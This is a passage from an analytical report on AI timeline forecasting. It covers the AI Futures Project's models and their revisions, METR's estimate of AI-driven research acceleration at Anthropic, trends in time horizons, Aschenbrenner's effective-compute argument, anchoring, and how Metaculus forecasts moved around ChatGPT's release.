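The 20x figure began as 32x, the median value in the group's larger model. The group lowered it because a company can benefit from having AI do a coding task even when it is less efficient than a person. Restoring 32x delays AC by less than four months, so the guess about the milestone isn't the weakest part of this forecast, though it often is in others.

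### The fuller model and its moving medians

The three-input version ignores, among other things, that companies may not be able to keep buying computing power at the current rate, and that AI that speeds up research should bring the next AI sooner. The AI Futures Model is meant to account for both. It starts from projections of a leading company's hardware and staff, adds the work AI can do, and calculates how quickly software improves. Better software and more hardware raise effective compute, which raises AI's ability to do the work, and the calculation repeats. Many of the settings are guesses, so the model is run many times with values drawn from a range, and the results give a probability for each year.

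The first stage ends with AC. In the second, AI develops "research taste," meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. This milestone is called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third stage covers progress after SAR.

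At first, the forecasters used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AC would need. Since August 2026 they have combined three methods, giving the most weight to uplift. Another method uses revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. They extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first reached AC.

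The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. This agreement is some reassurance, but less than three independent forecasts would give, because the same people supplied the guesses for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have subconsciously leaned toward the answer they already expected. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their values, but Eli Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his.

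Each forecaster then adjusts the model's output by judgment. These are their medians for AC after the adjustment:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first shift. The measured time horizons of new models had kept to the faster trend, and both forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Opus 4.6, and he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one, which changed his threshold rather than the measurements.

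The medians make the forecasts look more certain than they are. In August, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. He also reasonably adds time to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

### The trouble with the AI 2027 model

In April 2025, alongside the scenario *AI 2027*, the group had published a model that dated the "superhuman coder," a slightly stronger milestone than AC, to 2027 or 2028. One of the critics was a co-author, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which had worked on the timelines and expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Six months after publication, it cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had answered "Actually making it work" when asked what was holding coding agents back.

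The AI Futures Project replaced that model in December 2025 and described its flaws. With every setting at its median, the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder if time horizons grew faster than exponentially. The new one gave December 2031, about five years later. About two of those years came from correcting the old model's exaggerated effect of early automation. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, so a permanent doubling of research effort would have doubled the rate of progress forever. It also had a bug that inflated the speedup from AI systems between today's and the superhuman coder. The other three years came in roughly equal parts from other revised settings, from slower projected growth in hardware and staff, and from counting the hardware that researchers need for experiments, which the old model had left out.

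Little of this came from new evidence about AI. The group says that better modeling changed its views more than anything it had observed since April. A trend model's date can therefore move by years when the trend itself has barely changed. Publishing the model at least lets other people find its errors, which they can't do with an intuition. Within the next eight months, new evidence moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AC medians about two years earlier.

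### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these forecasts relied on little information about how much AI was speeding up the leading companies. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version of the report and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

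METR published the results of a longer investigation on November 5. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people, and looked at internal data on benchmarks, hardware, hiring and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

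The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

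The data also include models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration shows up only when these models are counted. If he is right, anyone who extrapolates from public releases would have missed it.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training hardware was not the cause, though other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company told METR of "signs of life."

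Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can examine the benchmark trend but have to take the 80% estimate on trust. METR took no payment and was free to say how much was redacted, which is a reason to take the estimate seriously, but not to treat it as a measurement.

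### From a doubling to 2027

Five days later, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to imply that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Eighty percent of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Kokotajlo had given SAR even odds of arriving by around the end of 2028. Now all of the authors expected it sometime in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress much.

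A factor of 1.7 could be enough to cause this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a modest speedup in overall progress takes a very large speedup in research work. Progress in AI comes from more hardware and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve at more than twice the old rate for total progress to double. She puts the factor at roughly 2 to 3, given the uncertainty about METR's figures.

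Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and hardware for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of experimental hardware. With the hardware fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises her estimate of the labor needed to about 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is a rough estimate, not a measurement, and she says much higher or lower figures are plausible. But Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about 12x.

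Starting from a 10x uplift would also move the date in the simple model from August much earlier. If uplift were 10x in early November 2026, uplift minus 1 would have to grow only from 9 to 19, which takes a little over one doubling, so AC would arrive around April 2027. This comparison is rough because Cotra's figure covers all research labor, while the model's covers only coding.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues dated SAR in several ways:

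| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simplified model of self-improvement by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
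| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last of these uses only the simulations from the August model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The remaining simulations reach SAR very soon. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later, because a speedup that had already reached 1.2 by May grew more slowly from then to November.

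The February date deserves the least confidence. It comes from the few simulations that the authors had considered unlikely three months earlier, and if the model has a structural fault, choosing among its simulations won't fix that. The authors agree that the model went wrong, and they examined several possible reasons without reaching a firm conclusion. They also wrote the post quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that it might contain errors, though probably not ones that would change the main result.

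The other methods don't all depend on METR's number, but the authors say that METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence. Their conclusions therefore depend heavily on an estimate with a wide range. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the bottom of that range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.2. That would not have surprised Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. At the top of the range, AI's contribution would be about 2.4.

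### Which curve, and how far along it?

Critics of trend models have long complained that the choice of curve determines the forecast date, and the AI Futures Project's own figures support this. In December 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that AC would arrive in 2034 instead of 2029 if time horizons grew exponentially rather than faster than exponentially, with his other settings unchanged.

The value that counts as the milestone is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% time horizon of one month would be enough for AC, or whether AC would require a horizon of 100 years. To see how the two problems combine, suppose that a model released in February 2026 has an 80% horizon of three hours, and that a working year is 2,000 hours. In the middle column below, every doubling of the horizon takes four months. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes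 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon required | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | January 2028 | August 2027 |
| 1 year | March 2029 | March 2028 |
| 100 years | June 2031 | October 2028 |

The dates span almost four years, even though every cell uses the same starting measurement. The last column assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together would then take 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in June 2029. The date therefore depends very little on the requirement and almost entirely on the 10%, which is very hard to estimate from a few years of noisy data.

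Kokotajlo argues for this kind of curve on theoretical grounds. AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and when they do, no finite horizon can describe them. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the upward bend begins. He doubted that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of it, because companies had begun to spend a much larger share of their money on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. They couldn't keep increasing that share indefinitely.

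Statistical comparisons don't settle which curve to use either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared different curves on four measures of AI ability. On three of them, two straight lines fit best, with "reasoning" models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several curves that bend upward also fit well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

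It is also unclear whether one number can describe an AI system's ability. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* quotes Natalia Coelho's observation that leading models struggled with some tasks that take people less than ten minutes but did very well at others that take hours or days. METR's November results on judgment suggest that this unevenness persists. A company whose AI has a one-year horizon on tasks that a computer can check could still need its engineers for other tasks.

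The authors have responded mainly by relying less on time horizons. They think that the uplift corresponding to AC is much easier to estimate, and that an exponential curve fits uplift better. Both claims seem right. Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x changes the simple model's date by a few months, whereas the plausible horizons in the table span years. But the authors concede that time horizons have the advantage that people can actually measure them.

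### Can employees judge their own speedup?

Most of the evidence on uplift is people's own estimates of how much faster they work. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

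The April figure of 4x met with particular disbelief. According to a post on Redwood Research's blog, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the figure taken literally would mean that having the AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. The author thought this was very unlikely, but would have radically shortened his timelines if he had believed it.

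Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this should affect the level of uplift much more than its growth. If staff exaggerate their gains by the same proportion every time, the doubling time is still right. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. They lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's usual trend.

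That assumption is doubtful, because people may well exaggerate more when a new model impresses them. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because the first is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo's own inputs imply slower growth. If 1.25x was accurate in September 2025 and 2x in August 2026, uplift minus 1 doubled twice in eleven months, or once every 5.5 months. That is close to the five months he chose, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the surveys' pace was too fast.

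Measuring directly how much AI speeds up work is possible, but it has become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers trials in which AI slowed software developers down in early 2025 and sped them up later. As AI became more useful, fewer developers wanted to risk being assigned to work without it, and those who did take part were no longer typical.

METR has since tried a design that avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make the same model-training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The pilot didn't measure how much either model improves on working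 without AI, and it covered only one task. But repeating it with each new model on a wider set of tasks would give forecasters a growth rate for uplift that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity.

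## How do past events serve as reference points?

Forecasters use past events as starting points for measuring elapsed time, growth and AI progress. They also use them to define a unit of progress and to estimate how quickly people will adopt the next invention. A past event can influence a forecast unintentionally when a forecaster has a number from it in mind and doesn't adjust far enough from that number.

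### Starting the clock

The anniversary article in 凤凰网 counts from the release of ChatGPT and concludes that no technology since the industrial revolution has risen so steeply. Part of the evidence is Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, which puts adoption of generative AI at about 53% of the population within three years. Personal computers, counted from the launch of IBM's PC in 1981, and the internet, counted from its commercial opening in 1995, spread much more slowly.

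All three of those counts start after earlier versions of the technology were already in use. Apple was selling personal computers in 1977, and researchers had been using the internet's forerunner since 1969. The comparison is therefore a reasonably fair measure of how fast the public took up a product once it was easy to get, but it is not very informative about how long the technology took to develop. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020 would add about two and a half years to the three years counted for generative AI.

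The choice of reference event can make the same forecast sound sudden or gradual, although elapsed time doesn't predict anything by itself. If general AI arrives in November 2030, Metaculus's median date, it will have come 8 years after ChatGPT and 18 years after AlexNet, the program that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously.

These are the main rivals to ChatGPT as a starting point:

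| Event | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | A neural network's ability to recognize images, in a contest it won by a wide margin | Progress in language, and anything the public could use |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Play at the level of the world's best at the board game Go | How AI copes without fixed rules and a clear winner |
| GPT-3, 2020 | One model's ability to do many language tasks after seeing a few examples | How hard it was for ordinary people to use |
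| ChatGPT, 2022 | Public adoption | How much of the ability already existed |
| o1, 2024 | The gain from letting a model work through a problem before it answers | Whether the gain extends to work that nobody can easily check |
| Coding agents, 2025–26 | Demand for AI that carries out whole tasks | How much faster the customers actually work |

OpenAI's o1 is probably a better reference point than ChatGPT for forecasting what AI will be able to do. AlphaGo helps explain why. It first learned by imitating expert human games, then became much stronger by playing millions of games against itself. In mid-2024, language models were still mostly at the imitation stage. OpenAI released o1 that September, and companies have since put far more effort into having models practice problems and learn from the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable reasoning model, R1, four months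 after o1.

Coding agents have the advantage that customers pay for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Sales on that scale are strong evidence that people find the agents useful, but weaker evidence that the agents speed up work, since companies often pay for tools before they know how much time the tools save.

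### The next "ChatGPT moment"

Technology executives treat ChatGPT as a precedent when they announce that another field is about to have its "ChatGPT moment." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the CES trade show in January 2025 that this moment was imminent for general robotics, and a year later he said it had arrived.

It is hard to say whether he was right, because ChatGPT was a modest advance in ability but drew an enormous public response. The robotics equivalent could be a robot that can handle unfamiliar objects or one that millions of people acquire.

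Robots' abilities improved quickly in 2026. In October, 凤凰网 reports, Nvidia researchers had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no special training for the task, control a robot that had to grasp objects. It succeeded 66.3% of the time, more often than a leading model built for robots. On 16 physical tasks set by XDOF, Astra's average success rate was 19.6% in early September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2% in late November. Both models still have trouble with split-second reactions and delicate handling, and a robot that fails more than half the time is still some way from being a household product.

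ChatGPT is a poor guide to how fast people will adopt robots. The same article attributes the spread of generative AI to three things: people could use ordinary language, they already owned phones with fast connections, and the cost of running the models fell by about 99% in two years. Robots could also benefit from the use of ordinary language and perhaps from cheaper models. But somebody has to manufacture, deliver and repair each robot, so no robot will gain a million users in five days, as ChatGPT did.

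A "ChatGPT moment" would be a usable milestone if the speaker added a test and a deadline, such as ten million households using a general-purpose robot every week by the end of 2030. There would still be reason to be wary of anyone who announces such a moment in advance, because OpenAI itself didn't foresee ChatGPT's reception.

### The same jump again by 2027

The best-known use of a past event as a unit of progress is in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI had made a huge jump between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that another of the same size would follow by the end of 2027. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could then do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Later in the essay he was less cautious and wrote that the world was "on course for AGI by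 2027."

To show how much the models improved, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2, which could barely count to five without a mistake, to a preschooler. He compares GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, because GPT-4 beat most students on standard exams. He admits that the comparison is highly imperfect and that GPT-4's abilities were uneven.

A deeper problem with using such a jump as a unit, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, is that AI ability has no scale on which one step always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does for temperature. We can say that GPT-4 was better than GPT-2, but not that a later model has improved by the same amount again, or what that would look like. School grades don't help, because the forecast is about abilities above the highest grade.

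Aschenbrenner's answer is to measure what went into the models. He multiplies the growth in training hardware by the gains from better algorithms to get the growth in effective compute:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3,000x to 10,000x | 100x to 1,000x |
| Better algorithms | 10x to 100x | 10x to 1,000x |
| Effective compute | 30,000x to 1,000,000x | 1,000x to 1,000,000x, best guess 100,000x |

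If GPT-4 took three months to train, a 100,000-fold gain would let a leading company train an equivalent model in just over a minute.

The figures for hardware are fairly solid, but those for algorithms are less certain because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Aschenbrenner had to infer part of the algorithmic gain from prices. GPT-4 cost about as much to use as GPT-3 had, despite being far better.

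Part of the original jump was also hard to repeat. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, computing power grew about a hundredfold in a year, which Aschenbrenner calls unusual. OpenAI had gone from a small experiment to filling a whole data center, which a company can do only once. He therefore bases his forecast on the longer trend, in which hardware and algorithms each contribute a bit more than a threefold gain a year, or tenfold together. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, this trend gives a gain of about 56,000x. That roughly matches his best guess, but it allows nearly five years for the second jump, compared with four for the first.

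Aschenbrenner saw data as the main threat to his forecast. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, while a large public archive of web pages held perhaps 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Research suggested that repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He thought there was a "very real chance" that progress would stall, but he expected companies to find a way around the problem, perhaps by having models practice as AlphaGo had. Companies have largely done so. By mid-2025, public estimates of hardware and algorithmic progress were also roughly on his trend, though with wide margins of error.

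The argument then requires the same growth in effective compute to produce another jump in ability, but the early evidence was against this. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that companies had carried out several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including the one for GPT-5, without a very large jump. Progress on programming tasks in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but it was steady, and quite different from what people felt when they first tried GPT-4.

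Aschenbrenner did much better at predicting what he called "unhobbling," changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He credited ChatGPT's success to such changes. One was training on human feedback, which had led raters to prefer a small model to one over 100 times larger without it. He estimated in 2024 that a chatbot could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a person thinking for a few minutes, and that one able to use millions could work on a problem for months. He also expected models to operate computers and to take in enough background material to act like an employee who knows the company. OpenAI released o1 within months, and agents that write and test software followed in 2025.

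AI hasn't completed the last step, from capable agents to what Aschenbrenner called a "drop-in remote worker." *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI ability. In September, METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

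Models are still weakest at judgment, though they are improving at that too. METR's staff rated the evaluations that models designed in its November tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best one, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar," whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

Aschenbrenner's date is a year away and could still turn out to be right. Several forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, but they base this on evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Their forecast doesn't depend on another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so a correct date wouldn't show that such a jump is a meaningful unit of progress.

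### How the starting date sets the slope

A forecaster who extends a trend can avoid comparing jumps, but she still has to choose where the trend begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, when GPT-2 came out, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

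For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Faisal reports that METR's November update put its time horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours. Getting from there to a working month, about 167 hours, takes log₂(167/40), or 2.06, doublings, and getting to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6.

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of one year |
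|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | October 2027 | September 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |

Changing only the starting year moves the one-month date by seven months and the one-year date by 20 months, and the gap is larger still for longer targets.

Recent measurements fit the faster trends better. The reasoning model o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Going from there to 40 hours in September 2026 is a sixtyfold increase in 21 months, or one doubling every 3.6 months, which is also the current rate Faisal gives. The two measurements come from different sets of tasks, so the match may be partly luck, but the 2019 trend would have produced only about three doublings in that time instead of six.

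Still, a forecaster who starts from 2024 has chosen that year after seeing the trend speed up, and needs a reason to think that whatever caused the change will last. If the cause is reinforcement learning, as Kokotajlo suspected, the fast pace may be temporary, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026.

The bend could also come from how time horizons are measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was around four minutes, so any trend that starts with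 it includes this easier range. But o1 had already passed that range, and horizons have kept growing quickly since, so it can't be the main reason for the fast trend.

The current time horizon is less reliable than the doubling time. METR didn't trust any reading above 16 hours on its earlier tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), and the human times for its newer, longer tasks are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-6 Astra's horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. On the 2024 trend, an error that large would move the one-month date by about three and a half months either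 way, which is less than the effect of choosing a different starting year.

These dates all concern well-specified tasks that a computer can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data OpenAI and Google have released about their employees' real work. For the 80% horizon, estimates that extend METR's results are 33 times what OpenAI sees in practice and 41 times what Google sees. Faisal puts the real figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

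A horizon of 16 minutes would have to double more than nine times to reach a working month. Starting from October 2026, it would get there in about January 2029 on the 2024 trend and in late 2031 on the 2019 trend. Even these dates may be too early, because Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees set may have been impossible.

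His numbers don't contradict METR's as much as the title of his article suggests. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that the times reflect someone new to the project, not an experienced employee. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a gap of 41x is well within the range it expects. It is a mistake to apply a date for one kind of task to another.

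### Anchoring

People can also be influenced by a number that has no bearing on the question. In a 1974 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, who then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. They had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% among volunteers who saw it stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. They called this effect anchoring and proposed that people start from whatever number is at hand and usually adjust it too little.

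Something similar may have happened to Cotra when she predicted the time horizon for the end of 2026. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra knew that growth might have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September.

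Cotra started from one number and moved too little, which looks like anchoring. But unlike the wheel, the long-run trend was real evidence, and it was sensible to give it considerable weight in January. One forecast that proves too low isn't enough to tell whether the forecaster relied too heavily on her starting point or was unlucky.

Famous dates raise the same difficulty. Someone who reads Aschenbrenner's essay and then predicts AGI for 2029 may have learned something from his argument, or "2027" may just have stuck in her mind. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to show some people an early year and others a late one, neither carrying any information, before asking for their forecasts. AI Impacts randomly assigned question forms and found that the way a question is asked can move an answer by 17 years, but that doesn't separate the explanations, because both forms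 supply numbers and they ask for different things.

A forecaster can run a rough version of the test on her own forecast by working out the date from at least two starting points before settling on a date. If Cotra had also extended the trend since 2024, using the 89-day doubling time that METR published two weeks after her prediction, she would have got about 90 hours for the end of 2026. Her median of 24 hours was much closer to the slow trend than to the fast one.

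## Did expectations move because of ChatGPT?

Between early 2022 and autumn 2023, many forecasts of human-level AI moved earlier, some by more than a decade. Most of the change on Metaculus had happened by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. AI researchers changed their forecasts later, at some point between mid-2022 and late 2023, and ChatGPT may well have been one of the reasons. But GPT-4 followed only 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and hardly any of the evidence can separate their effects.

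### The Metaculus date fell first

The Metaculus community can revise its median on any day, which makes it the best record of the order of events. These are dated readings for the site's two AGI questions:

| Reading taken | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-April 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| April 19, 2022 | November 2032 | – |
| June 19, 2022 | January 2029 | – |
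| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| *November 30, 2022: ChatGPT* | | |
| December 9, 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| *March 14, 2023: GPT-4* | | |
| March 24, 2023 | Around mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| Spring or summer 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

Several of the 2022 readings come from a blog post, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), whose author repeatedly checked the site and recorded the latest date. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the October figures. Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) gives the March figures as rough waiting times.

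The first and last rows come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which gives October 2042 as the forecast from "about a year ago." The median for weakly general AI had moved to before 2040 by mid-April 2022 and to early 2029 by June, so almost 14 of the nearly 17 years' fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For general AI, about two-thirds of the fall came before the end of October 2022. A reader could easily mistake October 2042 for the weakly general AI forecast just before ChatGPT's release and attribute the whole fall to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

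Counting in calendar years makes the later changes look small. In early April 2022 the crowd expected to wait about 20 years for weakly general AI. By June it expected to wait about six and a half years, and a year or so later, less than three. The wait therefore shrank by two-thirds in the spring of 2022 and then by more than half of what remained, although up to a year of the second reduction is just time passing. The spring 2022 drop was larger both in calendar years and as a proportion of the wait.

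The readings on either side of ChatGPT's release are imprecise. On October 31 the median was somewhere in 2028, and nine days after the release it was October 30, 2027, so it moved two to fourteen months earlier. It had already been drifting earlier since July, when it stood at March 2029. That drift slowed around the release if the October median was at the start of 2028, but sped up sharply if it was at the end.

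A third Metaculus question, which asks for the probability of human-level AI before 2040, gives clearer evidence of an effect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that this probability climbed steeply from January to June 2022 and climbed again after ChatGPT came out. By the fall of 2023 it was consistently above 95%, so later releases could hardly raise it. The ChatGPT release probably did raise the forecast, but by less than it had already risen earlier in 2022.

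### What happened in the spring of 2022?

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote at the time, in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), that the weakly general date had drifted around the 2040s for about a year and then dropped to 2033 in a week. He connected the drop with three results from the previous few weeks. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 made strikingly good pictures from written descriptions. Google's PaLM was a very capable language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper suggested that a fairly simple change to how companies trained their models would get better results from the same computing power.

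DeepMind followed these in May with Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Gato was directly relevant to the Metaculus question, which requires one system to handle both language tasks and a video game. Some forecasters had doubted that anyone would bother to build such a system. Between April 21 and June 19, the median moved another three years earlier, from January 2032 to January 2029.

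Alexander wasn't convinced that the April results justified the drop. They didn't seem to him like bigger advances than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and he felt there had been four or five equally exciting developments in the past decade. Yet the crowd had cut its remaining timeline in half in response to them. He also pointed out that the date had already been 2033 in 2020, so part of the drop only reversed an earlier rise.

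Alexander offered another explanation. Many of the AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the dangers of AI. Early that April the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted an essay there saying he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. The essay contained little new about dates, but it frightened people. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people in a small group adopt each other's views and then treat the agreement as evidence.

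The number of people forecasting on the weakly general question also rose that spring, from 284 to 354 in about a month. Under Metaculus's current weighting formula, the newest 70 of 354 forecasts carry about 87% of the total weight. If the 70 newcomers had all forecast more recently than everyone else, they could have brought the date down almost by themselves. This is an upper limit, because some established forecasters certainly did update. Still, even the best-documented change in expectations may be partly due to a change in who was forecasting.

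### AI researchers moved later

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers' expectations changed after the Metaculus forecasts did. Researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. The 2022 survey took place in the middle of the year, after PaLM, DALL-E 2 and the collapse in Metaculus timelines, which apparently had little effect on the average respondent. By the fall of 2023, the date was 2047. Whatever changed the researchers' answers most likely came after the summer of 2022.

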